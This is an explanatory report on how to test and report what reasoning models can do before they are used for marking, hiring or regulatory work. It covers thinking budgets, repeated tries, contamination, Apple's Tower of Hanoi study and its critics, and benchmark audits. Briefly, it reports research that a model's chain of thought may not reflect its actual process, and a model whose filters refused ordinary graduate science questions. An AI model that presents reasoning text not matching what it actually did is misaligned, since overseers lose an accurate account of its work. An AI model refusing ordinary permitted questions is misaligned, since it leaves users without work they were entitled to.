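# Testing what reasoning models can do before they are used in education, employment and regulatory decisions

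## What a claim about a reasoning model's ability asserts

A language model is software that learns from very large amounts of text to produce its own. A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. These models became mainstream during 2025, and schools, employers and public bodies now consider them for work that affects other people, such as marking an exam, teaching a pupil, sorting job applications or summarising evidence for a regulator. Any such use depends on a capability claim, which is a statement that a given model, set up in a given way, can do a given kind of task to a given standard. The claims that reach the public usually include only a model, a test and a percentage. The percentage tends to come from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that testers use to measure and compare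 models.

### What moves a reasoning model's score

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how reasoning changes a model's answer with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and wrote a justification to match. A reasoning model went through the riddle line by line, considered a pencil, a candle and coffee beans, and settled on a coffee bean. Researchers call this intermediate text a chain of thought. Producing it takes computing power when the model is used, which practitioners count in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. More tokens often produce a better answer, so a reasoning model's ability is not fixed when its training ends.

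The size of the thinking budget affects scores. *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a results page from the testing company Vals AI, covers 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, answered 85.86% correctly with thinking on, using about 10,500 tokens a question, and 79.55% with thinking off, using about 2,000.

How much a larger budget helps depends on the model and the task. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of models that use software tools over many steps, found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 23.6 points higher with a high budget than with a low one, while the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 varied by no more than 3.7 points. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) had models decide which proofs deserve a pass, a task closer to a teacher's work. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement with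 the reference verdicts stayed at 0.84 when it did roughly four times as much reasoning, while the cost of 200 gradings rose from $7.07 to $28.61. The smaller GPT-OSS-120B improved from 0.72 at minimum effort to 0.84 at maximum. Gemini therefore benefited from a larger budget only on the first task, though the two papers did not compare quite the same settings.

A token limit can also reverse a ranking. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026), the leading model changed with the limit on all three benchmarks. At 512 tokens on GPQA Diamond, a small Llama model scored 21.2% and a much larger one scored 13.6%. Both are older models, not reasoning models. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so neither score is much evidence of scientific ability; many answers were probably cut off before giving a letter. The paper distinguishes the ability to answer given enough tokens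 from the ability to answer within a token budget, and treats both as legitimate to measure. A school that pays for each script a model marks needs the second ability.

A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets at each problem. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, the September 2024 announcement of the early reasoning model o1, reports three scores for the model on a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. o1 averaged 74% with a single answer per problem, 83% when the testers took the consensus of 64 answers, and 93% when they used a separate scoring function to choose from 1,000. All three scores are correct, but only the 74% resembles the result of a student taking the exam once.

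Testers write pass@k for the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k tries, and pass^k for the share that it solves in all k tries. If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time and each try is independent, its chance of at least one success in four tries is 1 − 0.3⁴, or about 99%, and its chance of four successes is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. On real tests the gap is narrower, because failures cluster on the same hard questions. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, with tools, averaged 78.66% over four tries on a set of expert-written physics questions, and solved 91.38% at least once. If every question had been equally hard for it, the second figure would have been above 99%.

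A model with a calculator, a code interpreter or web search can do things that the model alone cannot, and with web search it may occasionally find the test's answers online. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the scaffold, the software that supplies a model's tools and instructions, changed results on one coding benchmark by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The company that hosts a model can also affect its results. In one of Epoch's trials, the effort setting for GPT-OSS was lost between an intermediary and the host, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

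Finally, a model chooses its words partly at random, so a second run can give different answers. Epoch tested GPT-OSS on GPQA Diamond with several prompts and randomness settings and got average scores from 74% to 80%. With 198 questions, it could not distinguish those differences from chance, and repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much. This variation affects *reliability*, the degree to which a model gives equally good results when someone repeats a task or changes it trivially. For example, a model used by an employer is unreliable if it scores a CV seven out of ten, then four after the applicant changes only the font.

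*Elicitation* is the choice of prompts, tools and amount of computing meant to bring out what a model can do. An exam board that tries a marking model with a one-line prompt, sees poor marks and gives up may have learned only that the prompt was poor. The opposite mistake is to keep adjusting the prompt until the model does well on the same questions used for the published score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), counts this among the most common and consequential errors in elicitation. It tells testers to tune on one set of questions and report results on another.

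### "The model scores 90% on a graduate science test"

Suppose the test in this sentence is GPQA Diamond, on which a score of 90% was once remarkable. By 1 September 2026, 26 models on Vals AI's list had reached that level, the best of them at 95.45%, and the company had stopped running the test on new releases because scores had bunched near the top. So the sentence no longer distinguishes a leading model from its rivals, and it omits most of what a school or an agency would need to know.

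A claim that names only the model leaves out the version and settings that produced the result. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that screened prompts on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, among other subjects. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company ran the model at maximum effort and let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer whatever Fable 5 refused. The pair scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond. When every refusal counted as a failure, the score was 55.56%, and Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. A college that bought access without the fallback would have got results much closer to the lower figure. Each score describes a *configured system*, meaning the model together with its prompts, tools, settings, permissions and human reviewers, as someone uses it. The same difficulty arose in September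 with Fable 5.1. Its score on a test of command-line work drops from 85.02% to 79.03% in Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) when tasks that needed a fallback count as failures.

The sentence also leaves out the number of questions. On a test with 198 questions, each one is worth about half a percentage point, so a two-point lead is a difference of four questions. At a score of 90%, the standard error, usually calculated as √(p(1 − p)/n), is about two points. Under official guidance, testers should therefore publish a margin of uncertainty with the score.

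The reader cannot tell whether the figure reflects one try or the best of several. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) sampled many answers to each GPQA Diamond question, combined them, and improved on single answers by about 6% on average. That would be enough to raise a model's score from the mid-eighties to 90%.

Errors in the answer key can lower a model's score. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, used a model to check 612 answer keys. Removing the 125 questions it flagged raised the accuracy of all twelve models tested by two to three points. This figure is provisional because no clinician had yet reviewed the flags. In the physics study, human experts audited 152 cases from three question sets drawn from public sources. They traced 148 to faults in the benchmark or its automatic grader and four to the model.

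*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which can inflate its score. A school that tries out a marking model on last year's published papers and mark schemes runs this risk, since both may be in its training data. GPQA is also public, and Bengio and colleagues report that most developers neither track nor disclose contamination. Someone who reads a score of "90%" usually cannot find out whether the model was trained on the questions. Testers can lower the risk by keeping questions private.

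Who ran the test also matters. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes scores as advertisements and complains that developers in effect "grade their own homework". So far, this suspicion has found little support on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI compared published scores for eight models with its own runs and found no significant difference for any of them, though its standard errors of two to three points meant it could detect only gaps of about four points or more. Six of the seven scores from developers were higher than Epoch's, and the average excess over all seven was about one point. This is good evidence against large inflation on this test, but it does not rule out small inflation.

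A score of 90% also needs to be compared with a *human baseline*, which is the measured performance of people on the same task. An employer who hears that a model sorts CVs with 85% accuracy should ask how accurately its own recruiters sort the same CVs. Even well-known baselines can mislead. Artificial Analysis, another testing company, describes GPQA Diamond as 198 questions on which experts with doctorates score 65%. But the test's makers chose those 198 partly because expert validators had answered them correctly. The 65% must therefore come from the larger pool of questions, and it understates how well the validators did on these 198. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to state how many people took part, how they performed, and how their test differed from the model's.

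The largest omission in claims about a model's ability is how it performs on tasks other than those tested. *Construct validity* is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure, and many benchmarks are weak on it. A school that checks a marking model only by comparing total marks may be measuring how the model responds to an essay's length instead of its quality. *External validity* is how well a test result holds under the conditions of real use. If a benefits agency tests a model on complete, typed applications and then uses it on scans with half the boxes empty, the test had poor external validity. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between test scores and practical usefulness. In one of their examples, models became less accurate on mathematics problems that included irrelevant information, which is also common in letters from the public.

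### What makes a setting high-stakes

The first mark of a high-stakes setting is that its decisions matter a great deal to the people they affect. Unlike a bad film recommendation, which wastes an evening, a wrong exam grade, a rejected application or a refused benefit can make someone lose a year of study or their livelihood.

Errors in such settings are also hard to notice or reverse. Rejected applicants seldom learn the reason, and the employer never sees how they would have done the job, so a bad screening rule usually goes uncorrected. Human review offers only limited protection. Bengio and colleagues warn that people trust wrong outputs when a model presents them fluently and confidently, and a reasoning model can give a page of plausible argument for a mistake.

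Repeated use makes a model's errors more serious. A hundred examiners make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, but one model with one prompt can make the same mistake on every script that triggers it. A model that marks 98% of 100,000 scripts correctly gets 2,000 wrong, and the average does not show whether those errors are scattered or fall mostly on pupils who learned English late. Concentrated errors are a realistic worry. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture correctly, but only 12% of those about Ethiopian culture.

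### Ability, dependability and better decisions

People often confuse three questions about reasoning models that need different evidence: whether the model can do the task at its best, whether it does so reliably, and whether using it improves the decision.

To find out what a model can do at its best, a tester gives it a generous budget, good tools and several attempts. This approach is right for someone deciding whether a pilot is worth the money, or whether a model has a dangerous skill. A high pass@k and o1's 93% are both measures of best performance.

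Testing dependability requires a different experiment. The tester keeps the system configured as the school or agency will use it, runs it repeatedly, and varies details that should not affect the result. A measure such as pass^k, which *Claw-Eval* uses with three tries, suits this purpose far better than a best-of-several score. The run that decides an applicant's case matters more to that applicant than the typical run.

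Neither experiment shows whether the model improves decisions. Testing that requires comparing decisions made with the model against decisions made without it, taking into account how people use its output. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which a model's accuracy on its own did not reliably predict how well a person and the model performed together. In another study, experienced programmers believed that AI tools were speeding them up, when the tools actually slowed them by 19% on complex tasks. That figure is dated because today's tools are much stronger, but the programmers' mistake is still a reason to measure a tool's effect rather than rely on users' impressions.

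What counts as an improvement also depends on the *context of use*, meaning the specific question that a model's output helps to answer and the part it plays in the decision. The International Network's guidance gives hiring as an example. An employer afraid of overlooking strong candidates will care more about recall, the share of suitable applicants that the model lets through. An employer with little time for interviews will care more about precision, the share of those let through who are suitable. A model that lets nearly everyone through has high recall but would be useless to the second employer.

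## Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking" and the replies to it

A claim that a model cannot do a task needs evidence just as much as a claim that it can. The best-known claim that reasoning models cannot do something comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025). Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave several models puzzles of increasing size and found that every model's accuracy fell to about zero beyond some size. The Guardian and the Wall Street Journal covered the result, and some readers took it as proof that reasoning models do not reason. Critics found faults in the experiment within days, and the Apple team later revised the paper.

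### The experiment

The team turned to puzzles because they suspected that the models' training data included questions from the usual mathematics tests. The models they tried did worse on the 2025 edition of an American school competition than on the 2024 one, although human contestants did better in 2025. With puzzles, they could keep the rules fixed and raise the difficulty by changing one number.

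"The Illusion of Thinking" tests reasoning models on four puzzles. Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of n disks with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles that number. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a line with one empty space, which takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a target order and may move only the top block of a stack.

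The reasoning models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from R1, and OpenAI's o3-mini at two effort settings. All are now well out of date. For comparison, the team also ran Claude with thinking off and DeepSeek-V3, the standard counterpart of R1. They analysed 25 answers per model at each puzzle size and let the Claude and DeepSeek models write up to 64,000 tokens. They excluded answers not in the requested format and used a simulator to check each list of moves. A single illegal move made the answer wrong.

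Shojaee and colleagues describe three ranges of difficulty. On small puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both kinds scored about zero, although the reasoning models' accuracy collapsed at larger sizes than the standard models' did. In Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. But the number of moves did not predict difficulty across different types of puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. The team guesses that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few of them in training.

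Two further results attracted most of the attention. As the puzzles grew, the models wrote more thinking tokens, but near the point of collapse they began to write fewer, mostly while far below their token limit. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. The team also put a solution algorithm into the prompt for Hanoi and Checker Jumping, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The Hanoi result is striking because the model only had to carry out moves that the algorithm fixes. The Checker Jumping result is weaker evidence because the algorithm printed in the paper tries moves and backs out of dead ends, so a model that follows it still has to search for the solution.

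"The Illusion of Thinking" concludes from these results that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Its limitations section is more modest and describes the puzzles as a narrow slice of reasoning tasks.

### How small errors accumulate

Tower of Hanoi with ten disks needs 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 moves. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole list right with probability p¹⁰²³. This is about 36% at p = 0.999 and about 90% at p = 0.9999. At p = 0.99, which would look excellent in a test of single moves, it is about 0.003%.

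*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same relationship to show that a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the task a model can finish. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% the figure is 693 steps, and at 99.99% it is 6,931.

A constant error rate per move can therefore look like the collapse Apple reported. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, which corresponds to an error on about 0.7% of moves. A model with exactly that error rate at every size would solve about 81% of five-disk puzzles, 43% with seven disks, 3% with nine and 0.1% with ten. Plotted against the number of disks, its accuracy would appear to drop suddenly, even though the model would be no worse at any single move.

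The real models were less regular than this. If the error rate were constant, the first mistake would tend to come at about the same move with ten disks as with twelve, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten and went wrong before move 50 with twelve. The Apple team also reran R1 at temperature zero, which removes the random choice of words, and it still collapsed at eight disks. This is good evidence against random word choice as the main cause, but it does not rule out accumulated error, because a model can make slips without any randomness in its output.

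A more direct test comes from Raju and Netrapalli's *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (2026). They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle, giving them a simple rule that determines each move. They also shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution would not work. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, following a curve they had derived from a theory of small errors. In this theory, small errors in attention, the mechanism that picks out relevant earlier tokens, add up until they cross a threshold and the model writes a wrong token. The curve has two adjustable parameters: r, which reflects the noise per token, and q, the number of directions in which an answer can plausibly go wrong. Predicted accuracy is the probability that a chi-squared variable with q degrees of freedom stays below q/(rc²), which is close to 1 for short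 lists of moves and falls towards 0 for long ones.

Raju and Netrapalli conclude that the Hanoi collapse comes from accumulated error rather than failed reasoning. Their evidence is good, but a curve's good fit does not prove the mechanism behind it. Their curve also did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all until they made the model use one fixed method. They also found that the simple formula, which assumes independent errors, fits real models poorly because errors within one answer are correlated. The 36% and 90% above therefore illustrate how errors compound and are not predictions for any model.

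A wrong list of 1,023 moves shows that the model could not write them all correctly in that setting, but it does not show on its own whether the model lacked the method or lost its place while applying it. Supplying the algorithm made no difference on Hanoi, so finding the method was probably not what held the models back. Apple's team and several of its critics more or less agree on this, but they disagree on whether carrying out a known procedure counts as reasoning. That question may not matter to a benefits office, because if a model gets one line of a 200-line calculation wrong, the claimant gets the wrong amount either way.

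### Lawsen's objections

The most widely read reply was Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, dated 10 June 2025. Lawsen credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing and has since corrected the paper.

One objection is that the models ran out of tokens. At about ten tokens a move, a 64,000-token limit is enough for the twelve-disk answer, which takes roughly 41,000 tokens, but not for the thirteen-disk answer, which takes about 82,000. So Lawsen was right about the largest puzzles, and the Apple team removed Hanoi with more than twelve disks from the revised paper. But the collapse began at seven or eight disks, where the answer takes between 1,300 and 2,600 tokens. In the corrected version of the reply, Lawsen accepts that this is far below the limit, suggests that the models chose to cut their answers short, and quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too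 long". That may explain some failures, but most of Apple's were illegal moves, which are mistakes and not abbreviations. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255.

The objection about River Crossing is correct and more serious. A two-seat boat can take at most three pairs across, a three-seat boat can take at most five, and a boat with four or more seats can take any number. In its June paper, Apple gave the models six or more pairs with a three-seat boat and counted them as failing when they didn't solve these impossible puzzles. Apple dropped these cases from the revised paper, explaining that the "puzzle dynamics shift" but never quite admitting that the puzzles were impossible. Its defence is that the models mostly failed much earlier, at three pairs, which is a fair answer for the models it tested. Still, three pairs is the most that a two-seat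 boat can take across, so even this puzzle leaves very little room for error.

Lawsen also objected to the form of answer Apple required. He asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks. He reports "very high accuracy" but gives no figure, and says he could not afford enough trials for a proper statistical test. His paper describes no case of Apple's graders ignoring a correct program, though some retellings include one. Apple's prompt asked for a complete list of moves and the team set aside answers in other formats, so a program would probably have been excluded rather than scored as zero. Lawsen's test does suggest that the models knew the method. But writing the program is much easier than it looks, because the same few lines of code work for three disks or fifteen, and many copies are on the web.

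A smaller complaint concerns Blocks World. Lawsen quotes a prompt that asks for the minimum sequence of moves, but the grader accepted any valid sequence, which is far easier to find. The revised paper prints the prompt without the word "minimum".

### Models with tools, and a replication

*A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025), by three researchers at Pfizer, argues that the models failed at carrying out solutions, not at reasoning, largely because Apple did not let them run code. The researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini a River Crossing puzzle with five pairs and a three-seat boat. Without tools, the model found no valid solution, and in some runs it declared solvable puzzles "logically impossible". With a Python interpreter, it solved the same puzzle and then one with 20 pairs and a four-seat boat. Its first plan for the larger puzzle was wrong, but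 it simulated the plan, detected the failure and switched to another method. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, had the same interpreter but submitted an invalid solution to the 20-pair puzzle. These are a handful of conversations, not an experiment with counted trials, but they show that access to a tool is not enough if the model does not use it to check its work.

The Pfizer paper also attributes the Hanoi collapse to running out of tokens and places it at around 13 disks. Apple's figures contradict this, showing the collapse at seven or eight disks.

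Apple argues that letting the models use tools would defeat the purpose of the test. The revised paper compares the models to a student who complains about having to do integration by hand when software could do it. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out what the student understands. This argument is reasonable for a study of how models reason, but it is a poor reason for a school or agency to rule out a system that people will use with a code interpreter, since what matters to them is the system as it will be used.

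In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues reran the two most disputed puzzles on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten trials per setting. To test whether output limits explained the earlier failures, they asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. Every answer was short, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did even worse, beginning to struggle at four disks and often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

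The replication got the opposite result on River Crossing. When the researchers used only solvable puzzles, Gemini solved them with as many as 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. It did worst with five pairs and a three-seat boat, the most pairs that a boat of that size can get across.

The replication supports Lawsen on the impossible puzzles, and it supports Apple's claim that short output limits do not explain the Hanoi failures. However, splitting the Hanoi task makes each answer shorter without reducing the number of moves that must all be right, so a failure at eight disks is still what accumulated error would produce. The 100-pair result is also less impressive than it sounds, because the solution repeats one simple routine over 197 crossings. With four seats, two pairs can cross together and one pair can row back, so every actor stays with their own agent throughout. The five-pair puzzle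 has no such routine, and the model often failed to solve it.

### The sceptics' case

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, welcomed the Apple paper. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he connects it to an argument he has made since 1998, that neural networks generalise well to cases that resemble their training data and tend to break down on cases that do not. He finds failure on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks embarrassing because first-year students can program a solution and the code is freely available. He accepts that many people also fail with eight disks, but replies that people invented computers to do such work reliably and that a machine with gigabytes of memory does not have a person's excuse.

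Marcus also cites Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, who doubts that a chain of thought is a record of reasoning. In his studies, Kambhampati found that the intermediate text does not always correspond to what the model does, and that a correct-looking chain can end in a wrong answer. He thinks people are too quick to call this text "thinking". But he thinks a system that only approximates an algorithm may still be good enough for some purposes. Mirzadeh, one of the Apple paper's two lead authors, pointed Marcus to the test in which the models were given the algorithm and only had to follow its steps, yet did no better. From what the team saw in the models' chains of thought, he concluded that "their process is not logical and intelligent".

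The accumulation of small errors weakens that inference, since a logical process can still make a mistake once in 150 steps. But it does not affect the practical warning in Marcus's article that users may see a model pass an easy test, such as Hanoi with four disks, and conclude that it has a general solution. An exam board would be making this mistake if it tested a marking model on one-paragraph answers and then used it to mark four-page essays.

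### What reasoning models have done since

Systems built around language models soon exceeded the limits that Apple had measured in single models. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that in November 2025 completed a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes more than a million steps, without a mistake. The models Apple tested had failed at eight disks.

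Single models still showed the pattern in the spring of 2026. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro (both since superseded), on nine puzzles. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but dropped abruptly as the puzzles got larger, often by more than 50%. They interpret an abrupt drop as a sign that a model relies on brittle shortcuts, because they expect genuine reasoning to get worse gradually. But they also give the formula for compounding errors in Tower of Hanoi and note that it leads to a sharp collapse, so an abrupt drop on that puzzle doesn't show whether the cause is brittle shortcuts or compounding errors.

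The strongest evidence against the broad conclusion of 2025 comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of the prime numbers and had been open since 1859. The proof also covers a generalised version and runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

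According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the proof's code within a day. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written programs checked the proof itself. Two of those programs have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks without errors. His page, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), also records a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, which passed on 26 November.

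Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge says he chose the two ideas to combine and guided Claude to the right setting for them, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but puts more weight on the human guidance. He also points out that the result depended on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people built over years. He doubts that the method will carry over to medicine and business, because they have nothing similar.

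Another such result came in September of that year, when OpenAI announced that one of its models had helped to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). A dispute over credit followed.

A proof of this size is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning models had reached a fundamental barrier in 2025. It does not contradict Apple's measurements, because it came from a newer model with an expert guide, far more computing and a program that catches mistakes. Catching mistakes can greatly improve the chance of finishing a long task. A model that gets 99% of Hanoi moves right has a 0.003% chance of completing ten disks. If a checker spots every error and lets the model try again, and each try is independent, one retry raises the accuracy per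 move to 99.99% and the chance of completing ten disks to about 90%. A second retry raises that chance to 99.9%.

Most of the work that schools, employers and agencies are considering these models for has no perfect checker. No program can certify that an essay deserves 14 marks out of 20 or that an applicant would do the job well. For such work, the mathematical results are evidence of what the models can do at their best, but they are little help in estimating how often the models will make mistakes when nothing checks their answers.

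### What a claim of inability needs

Before a tester reports that a model cannot do a task, someone should confirm that the task is possible. For a puzzle, this means running a conventional solver on every item. For an agency that tests a model on case files, it means checking that each file contains enough information to decide the case. If a file does not, the correct response is to say so, but a scoring rule that accepts only "grant" or "refuse" will mark that response wrong. Apple's scoring similarly counted models as failing the river-crossing puzzle with six pairs and a three-seat boat, which has no solution.

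The model also needs a token limit high enough for it to finish. Testers should work out how long a correct answer would be and add room for the thinking that precedes it. They should report separately how many answers hit the limit, stop early or arrive in the wrong format, since a truncated answer and a wrong one call for different remedies. Official guidance on elicitation covers prompts and tools, which need similar care.

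A fair format requires the ability being tested and as little else as possible. If an employer wants to know whether a model can pick out the applicants with a required licence, it should not mark a correct choice wrong because the model wrote a sentence instead of filling in a table. If the job requires a strict format, as it may when another program reads the output, testers can score the content and the format separately. Asking for the same answer in two forms is an easy way to find out whether the content or the format is causing the failures.

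Finally, the claim should state the model and its date, the tools it had, the sizes tested and the number of tries. Apple's data support the claim that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without tools, could not reliably write out the moves for eight disks, and later models cannot overturn it. The claim that reasoning models cannot reason goes far beyond this. The number of tries matters even when the score is zero. A model that fails all 25 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 11%, at 95% confidence, and after only ten failures the upper limit is about 26%. The date matters because these limits change quickly. Just before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unresolved until about 2035, according to Mowshowitz, and as recently as July they had expected it to remain so into the 2040s.

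## A review of 445 benchmarks and the retirement of SWE-bench Verified

The faults in Apple's river-crossing puzzles were found within days because so many people read the paper. Most tests of language models never get that much scrutiny. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks. It assessed their construct validity, meaning how well each benchmark supported the claims its makers drew from it, and found weaknesses in almost every paper.

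### How the review worked and what it found

The team started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, removed those that seemed off topic, and 29 experts read the remaining 522 and kept 445. In a trial on 50 papers, the automatic step scored 84% on a measure that accounts for papers both wrongly dropped and wrongly kept, so the review probably missed some relevant benchmarks.

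The experts answered a fixed set of questions about the ability the makers wanted to measure, the task they used as a stand-in for it, the scoring rule and the makers' claims. To check how consistent the reviews were, the team had 46 papers reviewed twice. Agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is only moderate, so the percentages are rough, especially for questions that required judgement.

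In 21.8% of the papers, the authors never defined the ability they meant to measure. The experts considered 47.8% of the definitions in the other papers contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning. Only about 41% of the benchmarks therefore had a definition that most researchers would accept.

Many benchmark makers also chose questions from data that was easy to get. They did this for every question in 12.3% of benchmarks and for some questions in another 27.0%. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American school mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its setters pick numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score does not predict how well it handles larger ones. An exam board would have a similar problem if it tested a marking model only on the specimen answers it uses to train examiners, because those answers tend to be clear-cut.

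Only 16.0% of the papers used a statistical test or an estimate of uncertainty to compare results, and 53.4% gave evidence that their benchmark was valid. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

The review leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review, and it stops at 2024, before reasoning models became mainstream. But its findings are about the design of tests, and a test whose makers never defined what they were measuring has the same flaw when it is used on newer models.

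### Eight recommendations, applied to GSM8K

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and try them out on GSM8K, a 2021 set of school mathematics problems in words.

| Recommendation | What it asks of a benchmark's makers | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|---|
| Define the ability | Give a precise definition and measure its parts separately | The definition is clear, but the problems mix reading comprehension with logic |
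| Measure only that ability | Control for side skills, such as arithmetic or a strict answer format | The makers gave their own model a calculator but did not build one into the test |
| Choose representative questions | Sample deliberately from the whole range of tasks and include reworded versions | Writers worked from varied prompts and people checked the problems, but there are no reworded versions |
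| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Say what came from older tests and what was wrong with them | The makers wrote every problem from scratch |
| Prepare for contamination | Keep some questions secret and check for leaks | There are no secret questions, and models later did much worse on a new set of similar problems |
| Use statistics | Justify the number of questions and report uncertainty | The set is large, and the makers reported the spread over several runs |
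| Analyse errors | Find out why models fail | The makers did not, though other researchers did later |
| Justify validity | Explain why the task stands for the ability | The makers compare it with other mathematics sets but say little about logical reasoning in general |

The review concludes that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics, but that claims about "logical reasoning" need more support. A school would be going well beyond what the test covers if it took a high score as evidence that a model can find the flaw in a pupil's history essay.

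Little of this advice is new, as the review's lead author, Bean, admits in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, which quotes an academic reviewer who called the recommendations "well-known practices for writing a valid scientific paper". The review's contribution is to show how few benchmark papers follow them. Official guidance on testing now gives similar advice.

### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

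SWE-bench Verified did better than most benchmarks on several of these points. Its tasks came from real work, experts had vetted them, and a computer could score the answers. For about eighteen months it was a standard test of whether a model could do programming work by itself.

Each task in SWE-bench Verified starts from a problem that someone reported in one of 12 open-source projects. The model gets the report and the code from before a human programmer fixed the problem, and has to fix it by changing the code. One set of hidden tests, which fails on the old code, then checks whether the problem is fixed, and a second set checks whether the change broke anything else. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, included many vague or unfair tasks, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers to a task. In August 2024 it published the 500 that passed.

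By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to faults in the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

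The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. One task's tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem report, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked for things that weren't in the report. For example, one report describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three.

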